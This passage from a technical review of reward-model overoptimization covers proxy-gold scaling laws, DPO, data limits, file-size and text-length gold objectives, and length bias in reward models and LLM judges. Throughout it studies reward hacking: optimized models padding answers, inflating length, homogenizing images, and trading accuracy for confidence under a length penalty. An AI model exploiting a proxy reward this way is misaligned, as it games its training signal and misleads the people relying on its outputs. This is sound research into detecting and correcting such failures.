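$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

of the proxy gain. If file sizes and noise both have a standard deviation of 15 kB, this share is one half. Best-of-16 then appears to save 37.5 kB per picture and really saves 18.7 kB, compared with 26.5 kB when the program itself picks the smallest file. More optimization wastes effort, but the real saving keeps growing.

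Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to extrapolation. As optimization moves outputs away from the proxy's training data, patterns the proxy learned there may stop holding. In their example, longer answers are always better in the training data, so the proxy keeps rewarding length after length has stopped helping. They associate noise with $\alpha$ and extrapolation with $\beta$, and $\beta$ did shrink as the proxies got larger. But they inferred this from the shape of the curves and didn't measure the two kinds of error separately.

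Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning raised the proxy score at a given KL but didn't improve the gold score, so its effect on the gold score was the same as stopping early. This fits the theory of exponential tilting, which gives the highest possible proxy score at each KL but no guarantee about the gold score. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may depend on their training settings.

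The amount of data mattered more. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but going through the same comparisons four times didn't. The size of the language model had little effect on overoptimization. Models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at almost the same KL.

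### Methods without a separate reward model

DPO and similar methods train directly on preference pairs, so they have no separate proxy to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that these methods still overoptimize. They trained language models of three sizes to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, with seven KL penalty weights for each method. GPT-4 then compared each model's summaries with human-written ones. As KL grew, the models' win rate rose and then fell. With weak penalties, most runs did best within the first quarter of a single pass through the data.

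The reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in $d$, the same shape as the best-of-n curve, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula, so the results don't favour either of the 2022 formulas.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to the training loss, which very different models can minimize. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the data contain one label preferring A to B and one preferring B to A. DPO's loss is at its minimum whenever A and B are equally likely. A model that writes A and B half the time each therefore has the same loss as one that almost always writes C, which appears in no comparison, and rarely writes A or B, with equal probability.

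Unlike the 2022 experiment, this one used people to label the training data and GPT-4 to judge the results. Some of the fall could therefore reflect disagreement between those people and GPT-4, as well as errors in learning. Using one program to label the pairs and judge the summaries would remove this ambiguity.

### How much gain the comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how $\alpha$ and $\beta$ change with the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. In their model, every possible answer has a gold score drawn independently from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability $p$. If the training data contain $M$ comparisons, no model with a KL of $K$ or less can raise the average gold score by more than

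$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The part with $K$ is the limit that already applies to an exact score. The part with $M$ arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers. The labels contain no information about any other answer, so choosing one outside the comparisons gives an average score. At most about $2pM$ of the compared answers are relevant to a new prompt, and even a model with all their scores could only pick the best of them.

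To turn this into a formula, let $Z$ be the gain from picking the best relevant answer in the data, or 0 if none beats the average. For any $t>0$, adding up the contributions of the individual answers gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{tZ}\big]\le(1+2pM)\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}.$$

Since $t\,\mathbb{E}[Z]\le\log\mathbb{E}[e^{tZ}]$ (Jensen's inequality), it follows that

$$\mathbb{E}[Z]\le\frac{\log(1+2pM)}{t}+\frac{t\sigma^2}{2}.$$

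The right-hand side is smallest at $t=\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$.

The table shows this calculation for $p=0.01$. The second column is the KL beyond which further optimization can't raise the limit, and the last column uses a standard deviation of 15 kB.

| Comparisons | KL at which data become the limit | Largest average gain | Largest average saving |
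|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 2.6 nats | 2.3σ | 34 kB |
| 6,000 | 4.8 nats | 3.1σ | 46 kB |
| 60,000 | 7.1 nats | 3.8σ | 56 kB |
| 300,000 | 8.7 nats | 4.2σ | 63 kB |

Collecting 500 times as many comparisons raises the ceiling by only 84%. Aouad and colleagues suggest letting the KL grow with the data, at about $\log(pM)$. A smaller KL leaves possible gains unused, and a larger one risks overoptimization.

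They also prove that the right choice of comparisons can come within a constant factor of the ceiling, though this factor falls to $\sqrt2$ only as the amount of data grows without limit. Their method ranks about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers by comparing every pair. With 300,000 comparisons, that is 774 answers, and if $p=0.01$, about eight of them are relevant to any one prompt. The best of eight is about 1.4σ above average, far below 4.2σ.

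The theory explains why the gold score stops rising but not why it falls. The proxy in the proof scores each answer at its expected gold score given the data. Optimizing such a proxy harder can't lower the gold score on average, so a fall requires a proxy with systematic errors.

The assumption that labels reveal nothing about other answers is also unrealistic for file size. Once a reward model has learned, from 600 pairs, that plain backgrounds save space, it can apply this to pictures it has never seen and could exceed the ceiling. In the formula, $p$ has to represent this kind of generalization, and nobody can measure it directly.

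### Testing the data limit

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, as the gold objective. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They then drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, applied best-of-$n$ with each proxy, and recorded the highest average gold gain each proxy reached at any $n$. The table shows how well four rules describe the growth of that peak for the smallest proxy. $R^2$ is the share of the variation that a rule accounts for.

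| Peak gain grows with | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| $\sqrt{\log M}$ | 0.992 |
| $\log M$ | 0.990 |
| $\sqrt{M}$ | 0.803 |
| $M$ | 0.571 |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt M$. They hardly distinguish $\sqrt{\log M}$ from $\log M$, because plotting one against the other over this range gives nearly a straight line, with a deviation at the midpoint of about 4% of the total rise. When the team added random errors to a third of the labels, $\log M$ fitted the smallest proxy slightly better (0.954 against 0.951). With error-free labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted the two larger proxies better, and statistical tests supported the difference. The choice makes a modest practical difference. With ten times more data, the predicted further gain is about 30% of the total improvement between 600 and 300,000 comparisons under $\sqrt{\log M}$, and about 37% under $\log M$.

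The fits also leave the line's height and slope free, so they test the shape of the growth but not the ceiling itself. The team increased $M$ by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so prompt variety could explain some of the growth. The proxy with 600 comparisons was trained on two prompts for one update, while the one with 300,000 was trained on 1,000 prompts for 500 updates. The number of updates is a less likely explanation because repeated passes through the data made no difference in the 2022 experiment.

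### The same experiment with file size

With file size as the gold objective, an experimenter could vary the number of prompts and the number of comparisons separately, because labels take almost no computation once the pictures exist.

If the smaller file always wins, a difference of 1 byte has the same effect on the labels as a difference of 50 kB, and the reward model's scores lose their connection to kilobytes. Random labels that follow the Bradley-Terry formula preserve it. For pictures with file sizes $b_i$ and $b_j$, picture $i$ wins with probability

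$$\frac{1}{1+e^{(b_i-b_j)/s}},$$

where $s$ sets the amount of noise. If $s$ equals the standard deviation of the file sizes, about 27% of the labels will be wrong. Running the experiment with both kinds of label, on the same pairs, shows how much harm the noise does.

Best-of-n is the easiest method to start with because it needs no training of the generator. The experimenter might save 1,000 pictures for each of 50 animals that the reward model hasn't seen, then score every picture with the program and the proxy. Let $g_i$ be the gold score of picture $i$ when the $N$ pictures of one animal are in order from the lowest proxy score to the highest. The average gold score over every possible group of $n$ is

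$$\sum_{i=n}^{N}\frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}\,g_i.$$

Gao et al. and Aouad et al. both average over groups in this way because it is much less noisy than drawing a few groups at random. When $n$ is close to 1,000, the result depends on only a few pictures per animal, so the curve is unreliable there.

The plot should include a third curve that shows the gold score when best-of-n selection uses the program instead of the proxy. The gap between this curve and the gold score under the proxy is the loss caused by learning the objective from labels. Files can't shrink below a few kilobytes, so the gold score will eventually flatten regardless of the proxy. If the third curve flattens at the same KL, the proxy isn't the cause.

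The next step is to train the generator against the proxy while the program measures real file sizes at every checkpoint. These results belong on a separate plot because the path KL of a trained diffusion model isn't comparable with the KL of best-of-n.

The same set-up could test remedies. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (2024) recommends pessimism, lowering the reward model's predictions for outputs unlike the scored examples, when developers have only a fixed set of those examples. *Bridging Model-Based Optimization and Generative Modeling via Conservative Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (2024) combines a pessimistic reward with a KL penalty, aiming to produce designs better than any in the data. An experimenter could train an ordinary and a pessimistic reward model on 10,000 pictures with their file sizes, hide the program, and compare how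 far the real saving grows with each before it falls.

### Published experiments with exact gold objectives

In the closest published case, *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) used text length to compare training methods on a problem whose true reward they knew. In one task, the shorter of two answers always won. In another, the preference data contained mostly truncated answers. The researchers trained a reward model on the labels, optimized language models against it, and tracked the real length. The table shows the average final length, where 0 is the best possible score, with the spread in brackets.

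| Method | Ordinary preference data | Mostly truncated answers |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 20.5 (25.4) | 15.8 (11.1) |
| Reward-weighted regression | 65.5 (36.7) | 15.8 (9.3) |
| DPO on fresh answers ranked by the reward model | 1.0 (0.0) | 0.0 (0.0) |
| DPO on the original pairs, with no reward model | 1.0 (0.0) | 11.8 (14.0) |

The gold score didn't collapse. Answers in the ordinary data averaged about 200 in length, yet the reward model still ranked answers usefully when they had shrunk to almost nothing. Tajwar and colleagues plotted their results against training steps rather than KL divergence, so they don't provide a gold-and-proxy curve, but a large fall in the gold score would have shown up in the final lengths.

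In *Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2023) used file size to label pairs of pictures and trained Stable Diffusion v1.5 on the labels with a version of DPO. Their method used only which file was smaller, yet it did nearly as well as methods that received the exact sizes, so training lost very little by using rankings instead of scores. However, the program labelled new pictures in each of the 400 rounds, so the generator never had a fixed proxy to exploit.

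*Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023) trained agents in simulated environments using a vision-language model's judgements as the reward, while also recording the environments' true reward. The learned reward was consistently inaccurate, but the true reward rose throughout training. The paper claims this only for its training budget, and the example with 300 draws shows why that limit matters.

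Other researchers use hand-written features as the proxy rather than as the true objective. *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024) started from length and added features until a separate "ground truth" reward rose steadily along with the proxy. *Better Call Reward* (2026) rewarded a legal reasoning model for surface features such as citations and legal jargon. In the second half of training, the proxy averaged 1.02 while the true reward averaged 0.03. This design tests whether the researchers chose the right features, but it can't show how a reward model goes wrong when its labels are correct.

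### Making the objective hard enough

The results for text length support the objection that length is too easy to learn. A program that counts tokens is far simpler than any proxy reward model, and a proxy that has learned that shorter is better will score answers of any length correctly, so it makes none of the mistakes the experiment is supposed to study. Researchers normally try to avoid this. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that they choose a gold model much larger than the proxy, to imitate human preferences that are too complex for the proxy to capture.

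File size is probably harder for a reward model to learn. Many image networks first shrink a picture to 224 by 224 pixels, which removes much of the fine grain that takes up space in a 512-by-512 JPEG. Two pictures can therefore be indistinguishable to such a network but have quite different file sizes, and a generator could learn to smooth the large shapes while leaving the grain intact. A reward model for human preferences would rarely have a blind spot like this.

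Weakening the proxy with less data or noisier labels doesn't fully answer the objection. Even if the proxy agreed with the program on only 65% of pairs, about as often as current preference models agree with people about pictures, its errors might be of a different kind. Random label errors average out with more data, but a mistaken belief about what makes an output good may not. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) found that accuracy on familiar data doesn't by itself predict how good a reward model is for training. Reward models that reasoned before judging were more accurate than those that answered directly, but usually produced worse results in training. Rafailov and colleagues also found no clear link between accuracy and results among models of the same size. By contrast, Gao and colleagues had reported weak evidence that proxies with equal loss on unseen comparisons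 are equally robust to optimization.

A better option is to change the objective so that the labels are misleading, for example by putting the target just outside the range of the training data. Suppose the gold score is $-\lvert n-400\rvert$ for an answer of $n$ characters, and all the reference model's answers are longer than 500 characters. The shorter answer then wins every comparison, so a proxy that learns "shorter is better" gets every unseen pair right. But as optimization shortens the answers from 1,000 characters to nothing, the gold score rises from −600 to 0 and then falls to −400. Tajwar and colleagues also used a target length, but they set it at the average of their data, where this can't happen.

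Another way is to include a rule that the reference model almost never breaks. For example, the program might subtract points for repeated sentences. If the reference model rarely repeats sentences, the labels contain almost no evidence of the rule, so the proxy won't learn it. Optimization may then produce repetition that the program penalizes, without lowering the proxy's score. Human preferences surely contain many rules like this, which nobody thinks to test because ordinary outputs never violate them.

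The experimenter can also plant a false clue, for example by selecting training pairs in which the smaller file usually has a blue background. If training against the reward model turns the backgrounds blue without making the files much smaller, the reward model has learned the clue. A target that depends on the prompt, such as 100 characters for each item the question asks about, is harder to learn even without a false clue, because the reward model has to use the question as well as the answer.

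To check whether this has worked, the experimenter can draw new pairs from the optimized generator and measure how often the proxy agrees with the program on them. The new pairs should have the same range of score differences as the original ones, because pairs with close scores are harder for any proxy to rank. If agreement falls from 90% on the original pairs to 60% on the new ones, the proxy is failing to extrapolate. If it stays near 90%, the objective is still too easy.

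## Comparing a length reward with a learned preference reward

Text length is the one simple objective that researchers have tested directly against a learned preference reward, with the same model, prompts and training method. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found in *A Long Way to Go* that rewarding length alone improved a language model about as much as rewarding learned preferences did. They concluded that the learned rewards were largely length rewards.

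### The 2023 experiment

Singhal and colleagues used Llama-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, and three sets of preference data. In WebGPT, people compared answers to general questions. In Stack, which contains technical questions from Stack Exchange, the preferred answer is the one with more upvotes. In RLCD, a language model wrote both answers in each pair and was prompted to make one of them worse.

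For each dataset, they trained a reward model and optimized Llama against it using PPO with a KL penalty. They then repeated the PPO training with a reward that ignores everything except length:

$$R=1-\left|\frac{\ell}{L}-1\right|,$$

where $\ell$ is the answer's length in tokens and $L$ is a target, set to 156 for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. An answer of exactly the target length scores 1, and an answer half as long or one and a half times as long scores 0.5.

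AlpacaFarm, a panel of 12 simulated annotators that run on OpenAI models, judged each model's answers to 500 prompts against the reference model's. The table shows how often each method won, with the average length in tokens in brackets.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% (100) | 50% (203) | 50% (59) |
| PPO on the learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
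| PPO on length | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| PPO on length, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight reference answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

With 500 comparisons, each win rate has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. The gaps of 1 or 2 points between the two rewards could therefore be due to chance, but the experiment could also have missed a real difference of several points. Even with equal win rates against the reference model, the two trained models may have improved different answers, so comparing them directly would be a stricter test.

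### Longest of eight and the KL penalty

Picking the longest of eight answers is best-of-n with length as the score, so it shifts the output distribution by at most 1.2 nats of KL divergence. On WebGPT and RLCD, these answers were longer than the length-trained model's but did no better than ordinary reference answers, so extra length can't explain why the length-trained model won on those datasets. On Stack, every method that reached about 250 tokens won 57% to 59% of comparisons, so length alone may explain the wins there.

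Removing the KL penalty made the largest difference on RLCD, where the win rate fell from 64% to 51%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty keeps the model from padding its answers with repetition, so the model has to be more descriptive to reach the target length. But without the penalty, answers averaged 163 tokens with a target of 120, so that run may have trained badly.

It is still unclear what PPO changed on WebGPT and RLCD besides length. A random-reward control would help to find out.

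### Comparing answers of similar length

Singhal and colleagues also tested how much of the learned reward's increase came from length. They grouped answers by length into 20-token bands, measured the change in reward within each band, and averaged the changes, giving more weight to bands with more answers. Suppose 100-token answers score 0 and 200-token answers score 1, both before and after training. If training lengthens every answer from 100 to 200 tokens, the average reward rises by 1, but the gain within each band is zero.

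The gain at equal length was 2% of the total gain on WebGPT, 53% on Stack and 27% on RLCD. The WebGPT figure is fragile because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. With a KL penalty three times as strong, the lengths overlapped more, and the shares were 15% on WebGPT, 57% on Stack and 19% on RLCD.

The covariance rule gives a rough idea of what to expect. If reward and length follow a joint bell curve with correlation $\rho$ and standard deviations $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_\ell$, tilting toward the reward raises them by $\sigma_R\sqrt{2K}$ and $\rho\,\sigma_\ell\sqrt{2K}$. Each additional token goes with $\rho\,\sigma_R/\sigma_\ell$ more reward, so the gain at equal length is

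$$\sigma_R\sqrt{2K}-\frac{\rho\,\sigma_R}{\sigma_\ell}\,\rho\,\sigma_\ell\sqrt{2K}=(1-\rho^2)\,\sigma_R\sqrt{2K}.$$

Singhal and colleagues measured $\rho$ among eight answers to the same prompt:

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of learned reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Expected share of gain at equal length, $1-\rho^2$ | 48% | 70% | 55% |
| Measured share | 2% | 53% | 27% |

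The measured shares are all lower than expected. The estimate is rough, partly because the bands mix answers to different prompts, but it suggests that training relied on length more than the reward model required. Writing more may have been easier for the model to learn than writing better. If so, length dominated the reward models less than the trained models' behaviour suggests.

### How the reward models came to favour length

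The preference data favoured longer answers only slightly. The longer answer was the preferred one 56% of the time on WebGPT, 60% on Stack and 63% on RLCD. The reward models picked the preferred answer 62%, 70% and 80% of the time, so on WebGPT the reward model was only 6 percentage points more accurate than always choosing the longer answer.

Singhal and colleagues followed individual training pairs and found that the reward models gave the two answers in most pairs nearly equal scores. When a model scored one answer much higher, that answer was usually the longer one, even when the ranking was wrong. They think a small number of easy pairs led the models to rely on length.

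They then balanced the data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. On Stack, this removed the reward's correlation with length. A model trained on the new reward wrote 148 tokens on average, fewer than the reference model, and won 57% of comparisons with the model trained on the original learned reward. But on WebGPT the balanced reward model was barely better than chance, and on RLCD its correlation with length was still 0.62.

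The effect also depends on what people were asked to judge. Scores from a reward model for harmlessness had a correlation of about −0.3 with answer length, and training on them didn't make answers longer. This makes sense because a short refusal is often harmless.

### Objections to the comparison

AlpacaFarm's panel may itself have favoured long answers, as Singhal and colleagues acknowledge. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) shows how large such a bias can be. A judge running on GPT-4 Turbo compared the same model's ordinary answers with those it gave when asked to be concise or detailed. The concise answers had a win rate of 22.9%, and the answers written with as much detail as possible had a win rate of 64.3%.

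A judge biased toward length could explain the Stack results, but that explanation doesn't fit the other two datasets well, because picking the longest of eight answers gained almost nothing there. It also doesn't fit well with another WebGPT run, in which Singhal and colleagues rescaled the learned reward during training. Answers from that run averaged 128 tokens instead of 230, yet still won 49% of comparisons with the longer ones.

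Longer answers may also be better. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) found that, in votes by users of a chat application, answers won 67% of the time when they were 2,000 tokens longer than their rival and 20% when they were 2,000 tokens shorter. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang found that length affected votes more than any other style feature they measured. As they point out, neither result shows whether voters liked the length itself or the extra information in long answers. If length is a good sign of quality on these datasets, a reward model that relies on it isn't necessarily wrong, though it has learned little more than how to count tokens.

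Singhal and colleagues also gave the length reward an advantage by choosing target lengths that they had found made answers longer without making them too long. The learned reward had no such target, though they had also tuned the settings of ordinary PPO for good results. Choosing the targets this way weakens the claim that length alone is enough, but only a little, because one number per dataset is far less information than tens of thousands of preference comparisons.

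Model size is a more serious limitation. In DPO, the implicit reward a model learns for an answer is based on how much more likely training makes that answer. Rafailov and colleagues found that length alone predicted this reward much better for a model with 1 billion parameters than for models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion, and better under a tight KL limit than a loose one. Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model with 13 billion parameters, but it was only slightly more accurate, and they didn't repeat the full experiment with a larger language model.

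### Controlling for length in evaluation

Dubois and colleagues correct for a judge's length bias by estimating how often a model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They fit this formula to the judge's verdicts:

$$P(\text{win})=\sigma\left(\theta+\phi\tanh\frac{\Delta}{s}+\psi\,\gamma_x\right).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\theta$ is the model's general advantage over the baseline, $\Delta$ is the difference in length and $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference. The term $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of instruction $x$, and $\psi$ is how much that difficulty affects the model's advantage. The function $\tanh$ levels off, so each additional token counts for less. After fitting the formula, they set $\Delta$ to zero and average the predicted win probabilities.

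For example, suppose a model is exactly as good as the baseline ($\theta=\psi=0$), but its answers are one standard deviation longer. If $\phi=1$, the formula gives a win rate of $\sigma(0.76)$, or 68%. With $\Delta=0$, it gives 50%.

With this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rates for concise and detailed answers were 41.9% and 51.6%, much closer than before. The ranking of 38 models also agreed better with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of anonymous answers. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the increase could be due to chance ($p=0.07$).

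The correction has the same limitation as the human data. If a longer answer wins because it includes a necessary step, the formula counts part of the win as an effect of length and removes that part.

### Length bias in current judges

Studies of newer judges disagree, partly because they measure different things. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 language models as judges and found almost no correlation between their verdicts and the difference in length between two answers. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, instead lengthened answers to about 2.8 times their original size, in pairs where an unbiased judge should declare a tie. He subtracted the share of verdicts for the shorter answer from the share for the longer one. Both studies tested these five judges:

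| Judge | Correlation with length (Norman and colleagues) | Preference for the longer answer (Soumik) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.001 | +0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.003 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.001 | +0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 0.003 | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.004 | −0.12 |

Soumik's test measures bias better because its pairs are meant to differ only in length. In ordinary pairs, the longer answers can hide a preference for length if they happen to be worse. But with only 50 pairs, scores within about 0.28 of zero could be due to chance. Only the scores for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro are clearly outside that range, so the data don't establish that Claude prefers short answers.

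The newest judges seem to penalize padding. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) padded the better of two answers and told the judges to ignore length. All five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, switched away from the better answer more often than chance would explain. Lukassen and colleagues count this as a bias, although padding can also make a clear answer less clear. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding. An early version of it was on the AlpacaFarm panel, which strengthens the objection to the 2023 judge.

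### Length bias in current reward models

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics. Each model compared a wrong answer with a correct one that was either about the same length or more than twice as long. An older model based on DeBERTa did no better than chance when the lengths were similar, but often chose the correct answer when it was long. Several leading models sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think this overcorrected it.

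On general prompts, the correlation between reward and length among answers to the same prompt averaged 0.10 in absolute value across the five models, compared with 0.55 to 0.72 in the 2023 experiment. The drop is large, though the comparison is loose because the prompts and answers differ. At a correlation of 0.10, length would account for only 1% of the reward gain under the tilting estimate.

Ordinary training can still produce a strong length bias. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), the scores of a standard reward model trained on a newer preference dataset had a correlation of 0.53 with length, and the paper's correction lowered it only to 0.47. These figures may not be comparable with the 0.10, because a correlation across all answers also reflects differences between prompts.

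### Corrections and their side effects

The difference between correlation across prompts and correlation within prompts matters because best-of-n and GRPO compare only answers to the same prompt. Huang and colleagues developed a correction that estimates how reward varies with length and subtracts the trend. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) reports that this correction raised the average score of 33 reward models on a standard benchmark by 3.11 points. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) tested it on five reward models and found that it reduced the average correlation between reward and length across prompts from 0.32 to 0.04. Within prompts, though, four of the five models favoured shorter answers after the correction, and in three of them the correlation was stronger than before.

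Fein and colleagues correct the reward model's internal representation instead. They take the difference between the average representations of long and short correct answers, scale it to a unit vector $p$, and replace each representation $h$ with $h-(p\cdot h)\,p$. This lowered the average correlation within prompts from 0.10 to 0.04. When the corrected models picked the best of 64 answers to mathematics problems, average accuracy rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%.

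Penalizing length directly can make a model less accurate and more confident. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO on a leading reward model's score, minus a penalty for each token. The strongest penalty shortened answers from 204 to 170 tokens, but accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%, and the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Without the penalty, accuracy and confidence stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. The likely reason is that expressions of doubt take up tokens and lower the reward model's score. Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change, so an experimenter who tracked only that would have missed the damage.

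Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published corrections for biases in preference learning and found that none came with enough evidence to show it had removed one bias without strengthening another. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), a paper on a large reasoning model, found that testing and correcting its reward models before training often failed to prevent length bias, so it monitored length during training and recalibrated the reward model when answers started to grow.

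### Does the 2023 result still hold?

None of these newer studies repeats the length-only training with a current reward model, so the evidence is indirect. The best evidence that learned rewards now contain more than length comes from *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026). Ordinary GRPO training on a learned reward doubled Qwen3-8B's average answer length from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. With the paper's method, which rescales the reward according to length, the model's score on Arena-Hard, a benchmark judged by a language model, rose from 77.2 to 92.8. Length can't explain that gain, because answers averaged 1,178 tokens, almost the same as before training.

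Better content may not explain all of the gain, though. On 30 pairs of answers with the same content, four of Soumik's five judges chose the version with headings, lists and bold type over plain text 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average. A model could learn to exploit that preference without making its answers longer.

The 2023 result is therefore still good evidence about the three reward models that Singhal and colleagues trained, especially the one for WebGPT. It no longer supports the general claim that a learned preference reward is mostly a length reward, since some leading reward models now penalize length. But Qwen3-8B's answers doubled in length, which shows that training can still exploit length when nothing in the reward prevents it.

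Repeating the experiment would give more conclusive evidence. An experimenter could train separate copies of one current model on a leading reward model's score, on length and on random rewards, using the same KL penalty and several seeds for each. People could then compare the trained models' answers in pairs of similar length.

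## Deciding which findings apply to human-preference rewards

A finding from a file-size experiment applies to a learned preference reward only if the cause of the finding is present in both. The cause may lie in the score, as when JPEG uses few bytes for smooth areas, or in the training algorithm, as when GRPO divides by the standard deviation of a group. An experimenter can check this in four steps:

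1. State the finding with its conditions, including the model, the training method and the KL.
2. Name the property of the score or the algorithm that produces it.
3. Check whether the learned reward has that property, by measurement where possible.
4. Run a small test on the learned reward that could prove the prediction wrong.

For example, training for small files empties the background because JPEG stores smooth areas in fewer bytes. No preference reward contains that rule, but the experimenter can still measure, in a few hundred pictures from the reference model, whether the preference score rises or falls with file size. If it rises, training on preferences should add texture, and a short run can test that. The second step is usually the hardest, because many papers report an effect without isolating its cause.

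### Growth of reward with KL

If the scores of the reference model's outputs follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, no method can raise the average score by more than $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ at a KL divergence of $K$ from that model. The proof depends only on how the scores are distributed, not on where they come from. The two reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested had scores close to a bell curve, so the bound should apply to them too.

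It has two limits. It describes the reward being optimized, not the quality of the outputs, and $\sigma$ depends on the prompt. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) generated 50 images for each of 20 prompts and scored them with ICT, a learned measure of how well an image matches its prompt. Both the range of scores and the apparent ceiling varied by prompt. At 2 nats, a prompt with a standard deviation of 0.5 allows a gain of 1 point, while a standard deviation of 1.5 allows 3.

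Checking whether the scores follow a bell curve requires no training. If they do, the best of 16 pictures will score, on average, 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. If the measured gain is far from that, the experimenter should drop the formula and reweight scored samples instead.

### Loss of variety under learned image rewards

Training can eliminate uncommon outputs that score as well as common ones, as in the two-mode example, because the model learns from its own samples and the score can't reward variety. Most preference rewards also score one output at a time, so they should cause the same loss of variety. Small differences between their scores may make it worse.

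Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on FLUX.1-dev with HPS-v2.1, a learned preference score. Their benchmark, DivGenBench, has 3,200 prompts, 800 each for faces, painting styles, layout and tone. The four measures are:

- *Faces:* the average similarity between faces according to a face-recognition network, where lower is more varied.
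- *Styles:* the estimated share of a collection of real paintings that the generated pictures resemble, divided by the same share for other real paintings.
- *Layout:* one minus the average overlap between objects' positions in different pictures for the same prompt.
- *Tone:* the standard deviations, across pictures, of saturation, brightness and contrast, added together.

The table compares the original model with two 300-step runs of Flow-GRPO and with D²-Align, the method Chen and colleagues propose.

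| Measure | Original | Flow-GRPO, HPS-v2.1 | Flow-GRPO, HPS-v2.1 and CLIP | D²-Align, HPS-v2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS-v2.1 | 0.310 | 0.367 | 0.343 | 0.343 |
| GenEval | 0.663 | 0.517 | 0.636 | 0.636 |
| Similarity of faces | 0.280 | 0.391 | 0.276 | 0.251 |
| Coverage of styles | 0.179 | 0.044 | 0.133 | 0.253 |
| Variation in layout | 0.563 | 0.389 | 0.506 | 0.636 |
| Variation in tone | 0.408 | 0.168 | 0.316 | 0.412 |

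Training on HPS-v2.1 alone reduced variety on every measure. The drop in tonal variety is especially good evidence because a short program measures it, without the errors of a learned judge. People noticed the loss too. Twenty evaluators looked at 80 sets of pictures and chose which of five models best reflected the requested variety. For tone, they chose Flow-GRPO 7.7% of the time and the original model 26.7%.

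Chen and colleagues call this preference mode collapse, but part of it is a failure to follow prompts, such as producing a glossy picture when the prompt asks for muted colours. Pictures made from the same prompt also became more alike. Only the layout measure tests this, and it fell from 0.563 to 0.389.

D²-Align corrects the reward before training on it. Chen and colleagues had noticed that adding the word "realistic" to a prompt lowered the score of an overly glossy picture. So they first keep the image generator fixed and learn a shift in the reward model's representation of the prompt, then train the generator on the shifted score. The last two columns are the fairest pair to compare because they have the same HPS-v2.1 score, 0.343. D²-Align kept or improved variety on all four measures, so it's possible to reach that score without losing variety. But the training methods also differ,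 so the comparison doesn't show that correcting the reward accounts for the whole difference.

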